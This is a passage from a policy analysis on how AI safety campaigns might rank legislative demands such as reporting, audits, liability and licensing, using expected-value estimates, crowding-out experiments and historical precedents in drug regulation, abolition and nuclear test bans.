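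Polls are even less useful for telling the demands apart. In October the Republican polling firm Inquire asked about 500 likely voters in Iowa and as many in Ohio about ten AI measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that every measure had at least 73 percent support in both states. Government testing before release got 85 percent in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio, while a ban on chatbot relationships with minors was among the least popular, at 73 to 77 percent. Yet the Senate has passed a children's online safety bill almost unanimously, while no bill on testing frontier models has reached a vote there. Popularity among voters therefore doesn't explain which demands advance.

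The national polls are just as lopsided. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, and *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members of both parties favour an agency and a government-designed test. In a Quinnipiac poll from late September, 81 percent said safety should come before innovation and 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China is important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank the two. Voters are rarely asked to choose between measures, so the most useful finding for someone drafting a bill is one cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments, and even to government testing.

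Polls can still reassure a nervous senator. Inquire asked about one trade-off, and 67 percent in both states wanted reasonable safety measures even if the United States would not always be first in the AI race. But a campaign needs a source other than polls for its estimates of what will pass.

### Four estimates for each demand

A campaign can compare its demands by estimating how much political capital and legislative attention each would take, how likely it is to pass, how much risk it would remove, and how long it would last.

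Cost is the share of the campaign's political capital that the demand would use. Only money and goodwill run down with use, so the estimate should mainly count advertising, staff time and the number of lawmakers who would have to take a vote that hurts them at home. Any unit works if it is the same for every demand. For example, a campaign can set its total political capital at 10 and score each demand against that.

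Each estimate of the chance of passage should refer to a particular text and a deadline. California's SB 53 became law with reporting requirements but without the audits that its sponsors had first proposed. Counting it as a single success would make audits look easier to pass than they are. Past rates, such as the high share of issues on which Baumgartner and his colleagues found no change in policy, help keep the estimates realistic.

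Risk removed means how much safer each year would be under the proposed law, if officials enforced it, than under current law. A federal reporting law would add less in 2027 than it would have in 2024, because three states now require much the same thing. Enforcement is worth estimating separately, because California's officials decided that the Hugging Face hack was not a reportable incident.

Duration is the number of years the law is in force while there is still danger to reduce. A revoked order such as Biden's scores low, and so does a law whose duties start late, as Illinois's audits do.

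Multiplying the last two estimates gives the value of a demand, and multiplying that by the chance of passage gives its expected value:

expected value = chance of passage × risk removed per year × years in force

Suppose that an executive order has a 90 percent chance of being issued and would last one year, and that a statute with the same contents has a 30 percent chance of passing and would last eight. If either would remove one unit of risk a year, the order would remove 0.9 units on average and the statute 2.4. But if all the danger falls in the first year, the statute would remove only 0.3, and the campaign should seek the order.

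The campaign then lists every combination of demands that fits within its budget and picks the one with the highest total. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack under a weight limit. Four demands give only 16 combinations, so the campaign can do this on paper.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) applies a related method to the harms that generative AI does to the media. A computer searches combinations of policies, scoring each policy by the harm it prevents, its cost as judged by experts, and how high a priority the public gives it. Some policies kept appearing in the best combinations however the researchers weighted the three factors, so their selection probably doesn't depend on one person's weights. The paper treats politics differently, suggesting that experts could remove politically unviable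 policies before the search begins. For AI safety demands this would discard useful information, because a demand with a one-in-ten chance of being adopted may still belong in the best combination if it would prevent enough harm.

### When one demand depends on another

Adding up separate scores often doesn't work, because the value of one demand can depend on whether others pass. The Institute for Security and Technology called the list of duties in the framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Audits need qualified auditors, and hardly any exist. The auditors need common standards, and the standards need methods for measuring dangers such as loss of control. CAISI would have to develop those methods afterwards. Reporting is much closer to ready, because Congress could copy the forms from SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own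 documents.

Even a reporting requirement can be delayed by an unsettled definition. Four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A campaign that plans for a law to pass in 2027 should therefore estimate separately when its requirements would start to apply.

Audits and liability make each other more valuable. The Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and disclosure a "detection layer", which shows whether a developer met its obligations, and liability the "consequence layer", which determines what happens if it didn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that audit records help to assign responsibility accurately after an incident, so a plaintiff can more easily prove a case against a developer that has been audited.

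Some demands overlap. A licensing regulator would ask every applicant for its test results and safety plan, so a separate reporting law would add little once licensing had passed. A campaign that scores both at full value counts part of the benefit twice.

Preemption can make a bill harmful through timing alone. The Institute warned that Congress could displace state laws the day it passes a federal framework, while the evaluations meant to replace them take years to build. Until then, neither would protect anyone. A clause postponing preemption until the federal rules were working would close that gap, and a campaign should treat it as part of its demand for reporting, not as a separate item to trade away.

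### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a campaign with 10 units of political capital and four demands. It assumes that each demand passes or fails independently of the others.

| Demand | Cost | Chance | Value if it passes | Expected value alone | Expected value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 3 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Audits | 5 | 0.4 | 25 with reporting, 10 without | 4 | 0.8 |
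| Liability | 6 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Licensing | 9 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |

Audits are worth more with reporting because auditors can then compare what a company has filed with what they find inside it. The campaign has the budget for any one demand, but for only two of the possible pairs. Audits and liability together would use 11, and licensing with any other demand would use at least 12, so both options are over budget.

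The score for reporting with audits starts with the 6 that reporting is worth by itself. Audits have a 0.4 chance of passing. Audits that pass are worth 25 if reporting has also passed (a 0.6 chance) and 10 if it hasn't (a 0.4 chance), for an average of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19. Audits therefore add 0.4 × 19 = 7.6, and the pair is worth 6 + 7.6 = 13.6.

| Combination | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
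| Reporting and audits | 8 | 13.6 |
| Reporting and liability | 9 | 12 |
| Licensing | 9 | 10 |
| Reporting | 3 | 6 |
| Liability | 6 | 6 |
| Audits | 5 | 4 |

A campaign that skips the combinations and ranks demands by value per unit of capital, the last column of the first table, would end up with a total value of 12 instead of the 13.6 it could have had. It would choose reporting first, at 2.0. Licensing comes next, at 1.1, but it needs 9 units and only 7 are left, so the campaign would take liability, at 1.0. The ranking is wrong because it scores audits as if reporting did not exist. Once reporting is on the list, audits add 7.6 for 5 units of capital, or about 1.5 per unit, and should come second.

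The best combination also changes with the size of the budget, so no fixed list of priorities, such as "our top three demands", is right for every budget. With 12 units, the campaign should choose reporting and licensing, for a total of 16. With 14, it should drop licensing again and choose reporting, audits and liability, for 19.6. Audits are in the best set at 10 units, out at 12 and back in at 14.

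If there is time, making the demands one at a time also helps. Suppose the campaign spends 3 units on reporting and waits for the result. If reporting passes, it should spend the rest on audits, which are now worth 0.4 × 25 = 10. If reporting fails, audits are worth only 4, so it should switch to liability, which is worth 6. The plan is worth 6 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 14.4, slightly more than asking for reporting and audits at once. This gain depends on the campaign still having its money and goodwill a year or two later, when some of its allies in Congress may have lost their seats.

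The independence assumption matters fairly little here. If the same senators support reporting and audits, audits might pass only when reporting does. If each measure's chance of passing stayed the same, the pair would then be worth 16, because audits would never pass without the reports that make them useful. Reporting and liability would still be worth 12 together, since neither affects the other's value in the example.

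### When the answer changes

Licensing becomes the better choice once its chance of passing exceeds 0.136, because 0.136 × 100 equals the 13.6 that reporting and audits would bring. A disaster could easily raise that chance from one in ten to one in six or seven, but it would also help the milder demands. If it raised the chance of reporting to 0.9 and of audits to 0.7, the pair would be worth about 25.5, and licensing would need a better than one in four chance to be worth more. So before switching to licensing after an incident, a campaign should ask whether licensing has gained more than the alternatives. It probably has if legislators have concluded that the companies can't be trusted to run their own checks, and probably hasn't if they merely want to be seen to act.

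Timing can remove audits from the best set. Suppose that the campaign expects the most dangerous models in 2027, and that audits, like those in Illinois, would not start until 2028. The audits would then come too late to be worth anything, which cuts reporting and audits to 6 and leaves reporting and liability ahead at 12. Even if the late start took away only a little over a fifth of the audits' value, liability would be the better demand to pair with reporting. Liability has the advantage that courts could apply a new rule as soon as it took effect, although it would deter companies only if they believed in it before the first case ended.

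A preemption clause can also change the answer. Suppose the existing state laws are worth 8 in the same units and the federal reporting bill would displace them. If the bill passed, the campaign would gain only 2, and reporting with audits would be worth 8.8. Licensing alone, worth 10, would be the better choice, even with its one chance in ten.

### What the method can't do

Small errors in the estimated chances can change the ranking. The pair with liability wins if the chance of audits is 0.3 instead of 0.4, which lowers the value of the pair with audits to 11.7, or if the chance of liability is 0.26 instead of 0.2. No lobbyist can reliably tell such numbers apart, least of all for a bill that has no text yet. The estimate for reporting can be less precise, because the chance could fall almost to one in three before the campaign should change its plan. The campaign in this example should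 therefore find out how many senators would vote for audits and for liability, and stop arguing about reporting. It should also have several people write down separate estimates and, when the session ends, compare them with what happened.

The values are even harder to estimate, because they depend on beliefs about the danger itself. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 for the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities, such as developing weapons or deceiving people, the panel put the chance at 21.5 percent if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and above 10 percent with "pragmatic mitigations". By these estimates, such mitigations would remove at most about half of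 the danger. The estimates are averages of opinion, the threshold treats very different harms as equal, and the panel answered before the incidents of 2026.

Believing that the danger is greater raises all the values in proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking. A different belief about how much mild measures can reduce the danger can change it. If someone accepts the invented numbers for liability and licensing but thinks that reporting and audits would achieve only half as much, reporting with audits is worth 6.8, reporting with liability 9, and licensing 10. Two advocates who agree about every senator's vote could therefore want quite different laws, and more research on Congress would not settle their disagreement.

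Expected value also doesn't show how often a campaign would end up with nothing. Licensing fails 90 percent of the time, while reporting and audits both fail only 24 percent of the time. A group that needs a visible success to keep its donors and volunteers might reasonably accept a lower expected value to reduce that risk, but it should admit that it is doing so for its own survival.

The example assumes a single campaign with a single budget, but real advocates pursue competing plans. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described several competing Democratic plans in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wanted a standards agency with an emergency switch to shut down models, Cantwell wanted constant oversight by government and independent experts, and Sanders and Greg Casar wanted a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trahan had published a bill centred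 on liability while also sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which many of her fellow Democrats rejected because of its preemption clause. Party leaders resented her for bypassing them when she proposed it. Hashim and Irwin point out that none of these plans can pass without some Republican votes, so the sponsors are competing for the same few senators.

Campaigns with the same aims can still waste capital by duplicating each other's work. Suppose two campaigns, each with 10 units, do the calculation separately and both choose reporting and audits. If the second campaign's effort adds nothing, they can expect to win 13.6 between them. If they pooled their capital, they could pursue reporting, audits and licensing, which together take 17 units, and expect to win 23.6. In practice a second campaign would improve the odds somewhat, so the real loss is smaller. The September letter reduced this waste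 by getting twenty groups to press for the same minimum, but it didn't divide the work among them.

Groups with different aims can still use the method together if each considers how the other's demand would change the odds of passing its own. A safety group might assign no value to bias testing. But if adding it to the audit bill used one more unit of goodwill among Republicans, and the support of civil rights groups raised the chance of audits from 0.4 to 0.5, the total for reporting and audits would rise from 13.6 to 15.5 and the package would still fit within the budget. If the addition drove away more senators than it attracted, the total would fall. Groups that disagree about adding it can at least debate these specific estimates.

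The example also assumes that passing a reporting law leaves the chance of winning audits at 0.4. If a first law made legislators more willing to pass a second, that chance would rise, and reporting would be worth more than its own effects. If legislators felt they had already dealt with AI, the chance would fall. If it fell below about 0.29, the campaign would do better to pair reporting with liability, provided the chance of winning liability had not fallen too.

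## Whether a small law helps or hinders the next one

A reporting law could make it easier or harder to win audits later. People who favour starting small think a first law changes the politics around its subject. It brings in officials who learn the field, gives companies that already comply a reason to want the same rules for their rivals, and gets legislators used to the idea that government has a role. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and *Policy Feedback* (Béland, Campbell and Weaver, 2022) surveys the research on it. The best-known American example is Social Security, which Campbell studied in earlier work. In the 1950s retired Americans took less part in politics than younger adults. As their pensions grew, they had more income, more free time and a common interest to defend, and they became one of the most politically active groups in the country.

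People who distrust small first steps expect a weak measure to lower support for a stronger one, an effect called crowding out. They expect voters to stop worrying once they hear that Congress has passed an AI safety law, committee chairs to move on to subjects they have neglected, and companies to ask everyone to give the new law time to work.

A weak law can also help its successor by failing. Jacobs and Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe self-undermining feedback, in which a policy makes major change more likely by imposing unexpected losses or making alternatives look better. The change need not bring stricter rules, though. If a reporting law produced thousands of pages that nobody read, Congress might strengthen it or repeal it.

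### Why a reversible first step is easier to accept

The most precise argument for starting small comes from economists who studied Eastern Europe after communism. Governments there had to decide whether to free prices, sell state firms and rewrite the tax system all at once or in stages. Dewatripont and Roland modelled that choice in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). In their model, nobody knows how well the reforms will work until at least one is in force. Reversing a reform is costly, and one reform works badly without the other.

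As an invented example, suppose a legislature is considering two linked reforms that have an even chance of success. If they succeed, the pair is worth 10. If they fail, the legislature will undo them, losing 12 if it has adopted both but only 2 if it has adopted just the first. Adopting both at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so the legislature refuses. Now suppose it can try the first reform alone and learn from it whether the pair will succeed, losing 1 while only that reform is in place. This plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the legislature accepts. Adopting the same reforms in sequence is worth more because, if they are going to fail, legislators find out when they have only one to undo.

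The link between the reforms then creates pressure to pass the second one. Suppose the first reform is in force, the results are mediocre, and legislators now expect to lose 1 if they pass the second. They would have rejected that at the start, when they could do nothing and lose nothing. But now they would lose 2 by reversing the first reform and 3 by keeping it without the second, so they pass the second. Dewatripont and Roland concluded that a government should order its reforms so that the early ones create supporters for the later ones.

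Gradual reform is not always better in this model. *Transition*, a set of lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, lists three conditions that favour doing everything at once: the interval between reforms is too painful, the first reform teaches nothing about the second, or the whole package looks very promising from the start. Staged reform also requires that delay do little harm, and delay is harmful if dangerous AI models may arrive soon.

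A reporting law fits the first part of the argument because legislators can accept it without committing themselves to licensing. It fits the second part badly because nobody would suffer much if the law stayed the same for twenty years, so Congress is under no pressure to go further. Sponsors could create some pressure, for example by making a clause that companies value expire unless Congress acts again. Legislators must also learn something from the law. They had to learn about the Hugging Face hack from sources other than California's law.

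Even a successful first step can reduce support for the next. In *Essays on optimal experimentation*, Willems (2012) considers, in joint work with Sweder van Wijnbergen, a reform known to benefit 68 people in every 100 and hurt the other 32, though nobody knows in advance who will gain. Suppose the government reforms one industry at a time and the first 40 people affected all gain. Of the remaining 60, 28 will gain and 32 will lose. If gains and losses are equal in size, all 60, a majority, now have reason to oppose continuing. Willems uses this to explain why Slovak voters removed a reforming government in 2006, when the economy was growing by more than 6 percent a year.

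The effect is stronger when people suspect that the government chose the easy cases first. AI laws have started with a few very rich companies that already published safety frameworks. Start-ups and publishers of open models, which the first laws mostly spare, could reasonably expect the next one to reach them. Willems thinks reforming one region at a time, as China did with its special economic zones, can avoid the problem under some conditions. American states are doing something similar with AI, since other states can watch how audits work in Illinois before adopting them.

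### What climate policy shows

Climate policy offers the largest body of evidence on the order in which policies are adopted. Most economists think the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gas emissions is to put a price on them, through a tax or tradable permits, but few governments began there. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes how California and the European Union first supported clean energy directly, which lowered the cost of the technology and created companies with an interest in stricter climate policy. An earlier study by Meckling and other colleagues covered 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013. Nearly two-thirds had first required or subsidised renewable electricity, according to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*.

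In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and the journal article *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and seven co-authors describe four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and inaction elsewhere, which draws polluting businesses away. They argue that an early policy helps only if it lowers a barrier that is holding back the next one.

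California's Air Resources Board, for instance, had regulated smog for decades before it took on greenhouse gases, so it already had expert staff and a working relationship with the legislature. In 2010 opponents put a measure on the ballot that would in effect have repealed the state's climate programme. Utilities and renewable energy companies, whose support earlier policies had helped to build, were among those who opposed the measure, and voters rejected it. Germany removed an institutional barrier in 2002 by moving responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which favoured established industry, to the environment ministry.

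Early policies can also create barriers to later ones. Pahle and his co-authors cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry opposes stricter carbon pricing if it would replace the subsidies the industry depends on. Meckling and his co-authors also warn about companies that collect excessive subsidies and about policies that become hard to replace. Similarly, to protect their business, the private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license might lobby against government testers who did the job better.

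*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) tested the pattern across countries. It sorted climate policies into 48 combinations of eight types and six sectors and counted how many each country had used over time. Of the 15 countries in the sample with a national carbon price, 12 tended to adopt it after every other type of policy. The 15 had used an average of 29.5 combinations when they adopted a carbon price, compared with 19.7 in 2015 for countries without one. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher price. The average time from the other policies to carbon pricing ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to 18 in Canada.

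Linsenmeier and his co-authors do not claim that the earlier policies caused the later one. Part of the association disappears once they account for differences such as national income. Five of the 15 countries joined the same European permit scheme, so the sample contains fewer than 15 independent decisions. The same order would also appear if countries adopted the easy policies first only because they were easy, even if those policies did nothing to help the hard one or delayed it. Several of the largest emitters still have no carbon price, although they have adopted about as many kinds of policy as the carbon-pricing countries had when they introduced one.

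The United States then tried to create feedback on purpose with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Democrats expected the law to pay for factories and solar farms that voters would rally to protect, according to Shift Key's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* (2026). In 2025 Republicans in Congress repealed many of its climate provisions. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, an opinion article, notes that all 14 House Republicans still in office who had asked the Speaker to keep the law's clean energy tax credits voted for the repeal. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* blames several things, including weak efforts to organise the workers who benefited and voters' failure to connect the new jobs with the federal law. Three years was also a short time for new industries to become politically powerful, and few members of Congress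 will defy their party's president on his main bill.

Clean energy subsidies gave particular companies money, and so a reason to lobby. The comparison is less encouraging for AI reporting laws because they give companies paperwork instead. Funding for public testing and a legal requirement to hire auditors are closer to the climate model because they create organisations that would gain from stronger rules. Peng's *What About Emissions?* describes a study that found subsidies insufficient on their own but possibly the right place to start.

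### Experiments on crowding out

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the most direct test of crowding out in 2019. They asked people to imagine that they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. For some participants, the tax was the only option. Others could adopt the tax, a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, or both. The nudge would cut emissions far less than the tax, but it would cost people almost nothing.

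In the first experiment, with 201 people recruited online, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option and 55 percent when the nudge was also available. A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72 to 63 percent, which could have been chance. When the description of the tax emphasized how much it would raise household bills, support fell to 46 percent without the nudge and 38 percent with it, a difference that could also have been chance. A later experiment with the same description found a much larger drop, from 45 to 26 percent.

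That experiment also ruled out the explanation that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Some participants got a nudge about retirement savings instead of electricity, and their support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent. The mild policy lowered support for the strong one only when both dealt with the same problem.

Support for the tax also depended on the order of the questions. It was 61 percent among people who decided on the tax before they heard about the nudge and 43 percent among those who decided on the nudge first. Support for the nudge stayed around 86 percent in either order. The researchers found much the same when they paired a retirement savings nudge with higher Social Security contributions. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had worked on policy, support for the carbon tax was 76 percent when the tax question came first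 and 59 percent when the nudge came first.

The last experiment tested ways to prevent the drop. Putting the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 percent, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Support returned to 72 percent when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, and to 73 percent when they explained that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

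These were hypothetical choices by individuals who had a few minutes to think. Legislators face lobbyists, party leaders and the next election, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts for years after a law passes. In the previous section's worked example, a campaign should stop pairing reporting with audits if a reporting law lowers the chance of winning audits from 0.4 to below 0.29. A drop proportional to the first experiment's would leave that chance at 0.31, and one proportional to the largest drop would leave it at 0.23. Crowding out on the scale of these surveys could therefore change a campaign's plan, although survey percentages are a poor guide to votes in Congress.

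It is easy to tell people how little the first measure does. The sponsor of a reporting law could say at the signing that it would not stop any company from releasing a dangerous model. But politicians usually want to claim a bigger victory, and advocates who want to please donors are tempted to do the same.

### Drugs: from labels to proof

History can show what happens over decades, which surveys cannot. The United States began regulating medicines nationally with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which was mainly about labels. Makers had to disclose dangerous ingredients such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine, and could not lie about what a product contained, but they could still sell almost anything. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove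 an intent to defraud.

The agency that enforced the law became the Food and Drug Administration. By 1933 its officials were pressing to replace the law and had put together an exhibition of harmful products they had no power to remove. Reporters called it the "Chamber of Horrors". A senator introduced a new bill that June. Makers of patent medicines and many newspapers that carried their advertising opposed it, and it stalled for more than four years.

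In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No rule required the company to test the product for safety. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Congress strengthened a pending bill and passed it in June 1938. The law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

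The next drug law followed the same course. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug companies in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961 that dealt largely with prices and patents but would also have required proof that drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened it badly. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep asking for more evidence. That October Congress passed a stronger bill, without the patent provisions. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

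The early laws helped the later ones. They created an agency that documented its own lack of power, wrote much of the next bill, and in 1962 had a success that Congress could build on. But it took 56 years to get from labeling rules to required approval, and both big steps came only after a disaster.

### The slave trade before slavery

In May 1787 a small, mostly Quaker group formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Granville Sharp, the best-known member, wanted to oppose slavery itself. The others thought they could not abolish both. Parliament plainly had the power to regulate shipping, but a law against slavery would attack planters' property and the rights of colonial assemblies. They also expected that planters who could no longer buy people from Africa would have to treat the people they already enslaved better, and that slavery would gradually die out.

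Britain took 20 years to abolish its slave trade. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end it gradually, but the House of Lords delayed and war with France made reform look dangerous. In 1806 the abolitionists won a narrower law, presented as a war measure, that stopped British ships from supplying the colonies of foreign powers. The law ended a large part of the trade and weakened the merchants who defended it. The full ban passed the next year, with a Commons vote of 283 to 16.

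Slavery did not die out after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and the movement lost energy after that victory. It worked mainly on enforcing the ban and persuading other countries to copy it, and did not start a national campaign against slavery until 1823. One of its measures was a kind of reporting law that required colonies, beginning with Trinidad in 1812, to keep registers of enslaved people so that smuggling could be detected. The registers showed that the enslaved population in the sugar colonies was shrinking, and Thomas Fowell Buxton, the movement's leader in Parliament, used the figures to argue that slavery was killing people.

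Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, after two events the abolitionists had not planned. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled at the end of 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 had removed many of the seats that planters' allies held. The law gave owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the people it freed keep working for them as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

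The committee of 1787 was probably right that an immediate attack on slavery would have failed, and the first law did not prevent the second. But its members had expected slavery to wither without new captives, and it didn't. About 800,000 people were still enslaved when the second law passed, 26 years after the first.

### The test ban that stopped halfway

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, spreading radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found strontium-90 from the explosions in children's teeth. Public protest grew, and in 1958 the two governments and Britain began negotiating a ban on all tests. They disagreed about verification. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and by 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory while the Soviets offered two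 or three.

The negotiators settled for a partial ban. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, and in its preamble the parties promised to seek an end to all tests. To win the support of his military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. The United States conducted most of its roughly 1,050 tests after it signed.

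The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, even though France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It also removed the part of the problem that people could see. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how American protest against nuclear weapons faded after 1963. He gave several reasons, including the Vietnam War and the public's belief that the danger had shrunk.

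Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Whether the partial treaty caused the delay is uncertain. Governments were already disputing inspections, and without the compromise there might have been no treaty at all. Still, Kennedy's promise strengthened the laboratories that later opposed a full ban, and the end of fallout weakened the public movement that wanted one.

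### What separates the cases

| First step | Next binding step | Years between | What came just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug labels, 1906 | Evidence of safety, 1938 | 32 | Mass poisoning; bill already pending |
| Evidence of safety, 1938 | Proof of efficacy and approval, 1962 | 24 | Thalidomide; bill already pending |
| British ban on the slave trade, 1807 | End of slavery, 1833 | 26 | Rebellion and electoral reform |
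| Partial test ban, 1963 | Comprehensive treaty, 1996, not in force | 33, to signature | End of the Cold War |
| US toxic release reports, 1986 | Clean Air Act limits, 1990 | 4 | New president; first published figures |
| US rules on dietary supplements, 1994 | None requiring approval | 32 so far | Not applicable |

Famous sequences of laws are famous partly because the later laws passed, so they make starting small look more reliable than it is. The last row is a lesser-known case, a 1994 law that lets companies sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without approval and requires only that they notify the FDA before selling some new ingredients. The agency must show that a supplement is unsafe before it can remove it. Ephedra, a weight-loss ingredient, was linked to more than 100 deaths before the agency banned it in 2004. The same agency now had a weak first law and a disaster, but in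 2006 Congress only added a requirement that companies report serious injuries. To estimate fairly how often small laws lead to large ones, we would need a list of all the small laws, including many that nobody remembers.

With so few cases, any explanation of the differences is tentative, but four conditions fit them fairly well.

Where a small law was followed by further ones, the remaining harm had stayed visible. Labelling did not stop poisonings, and the British registers recorded the deaths that slavery went on causing. The test ban, by contrast, removed the fallout and hid the explosions underground. A reporting law on AI removes no harm by itself, so in this respect it is safer than the test ban. But an official summary listing few incidents could reassure people, which is another reason to insist that the definition of an incident include near misses.

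A first law is also more useful if it leaves behind an organisation that can gather evidence and wants stronger powers, as the FDA did. The test ban created no such body, though governments paid for research on detecting explosions, which eventually made a full ban easier to verify. A federal AI law that sent reports to an office with no staff would resemble the test ban in this respect. A law that put CAISI into statute, gave it the reports and let it publish what it could not do would come closer to the FDA of 1933. New York's new office, which can add reporting requirements by rule, is a small example of such a body.

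Supporters of a small law should not give up the next one to get it passed. Kennedy secured the partial test ban by promising to keep testing underground. In AI policy, the equivalent concession would be a preemption clause that bars states from requiring audits, or immunity that protects companies from lawsuits. A preemption clause would stop states from trying stronger rules while Congress did nothing further. The British ban on the slave trade in 1807 contained no promise to leave slavery alone, though its supporters assured planters that they were not seeking immediate emancipation.

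Both big steps in drug law depended on a bill that was already in Congress when the disaster came. Having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee success, since negotiators discussed a comprehensive test ban for five years before giving it up. Still, a campaign could prepare for the next shock by having sponsors introduce a bill on compulsory testing or emergency authority in the same month that a reporting law passes. This would also show voters and legislators that the first law leaves work to do, much as the experimenters did when they explained how little the nudge would achieve.

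American states have moved much faster than any of these examples. Within about a year of California's transparency law, Illinois had required independent audits and California had adopted standards for auditors. This could be policy feedback, since legislators in Illinois could copy most of a law that had survived industry opposition. The alarming models and incidents of 2026 could also explain it, since they would have made audits more popular anyway. No state has yet gone from reporting to licensing or a general power to stop a model, which would be the harder step.

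If Congress passed a reporting law in 2027, binding limits would arrive in 2031 at the pace of the quickest precedent in the table, between 2032 and 2045 at the pace of the climate policies, and in 2051 at the pace of drug law after 1938. An advocate who expects the most dangerous models within five years therefore cannot count on the usual progression from reporting to binding limits happening in time. For that advocate, a reporting law is worth roughly what it achieves by itself, plus whatever it adds to the government's ability to act quickly after a disaster.

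## Asking for more than can pass

An advocate who cannot wait decades for a reporting law to lead to binding limits might ask for the limits now, knowing that Congress will almost certainly refuse. The worked example gives a campaign little reason to do this, because it counts a failed demand as worth nothing. Advocates offer three reasons to ask anyway. A failed demand may get people used to an idea they had never considered, or make a smaller demand look moderate. And someone who believes only a ban would be enough may feel that honesty requires saying so, whatever the effect.

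### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best-known failure in AI safety legislation is California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or greatly assist a "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if that risk was unreasonable. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a license, but the attorney general could have sued those that judged carelessly. Outside auditors would have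 checked compliance every year from 2026.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that it would discourage developers from publishing open models by holding them responsible for how other people used those models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before anyone was hurt. Anthropic, which had asked for these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Leicht points out that most of the other critics did not change their minds.

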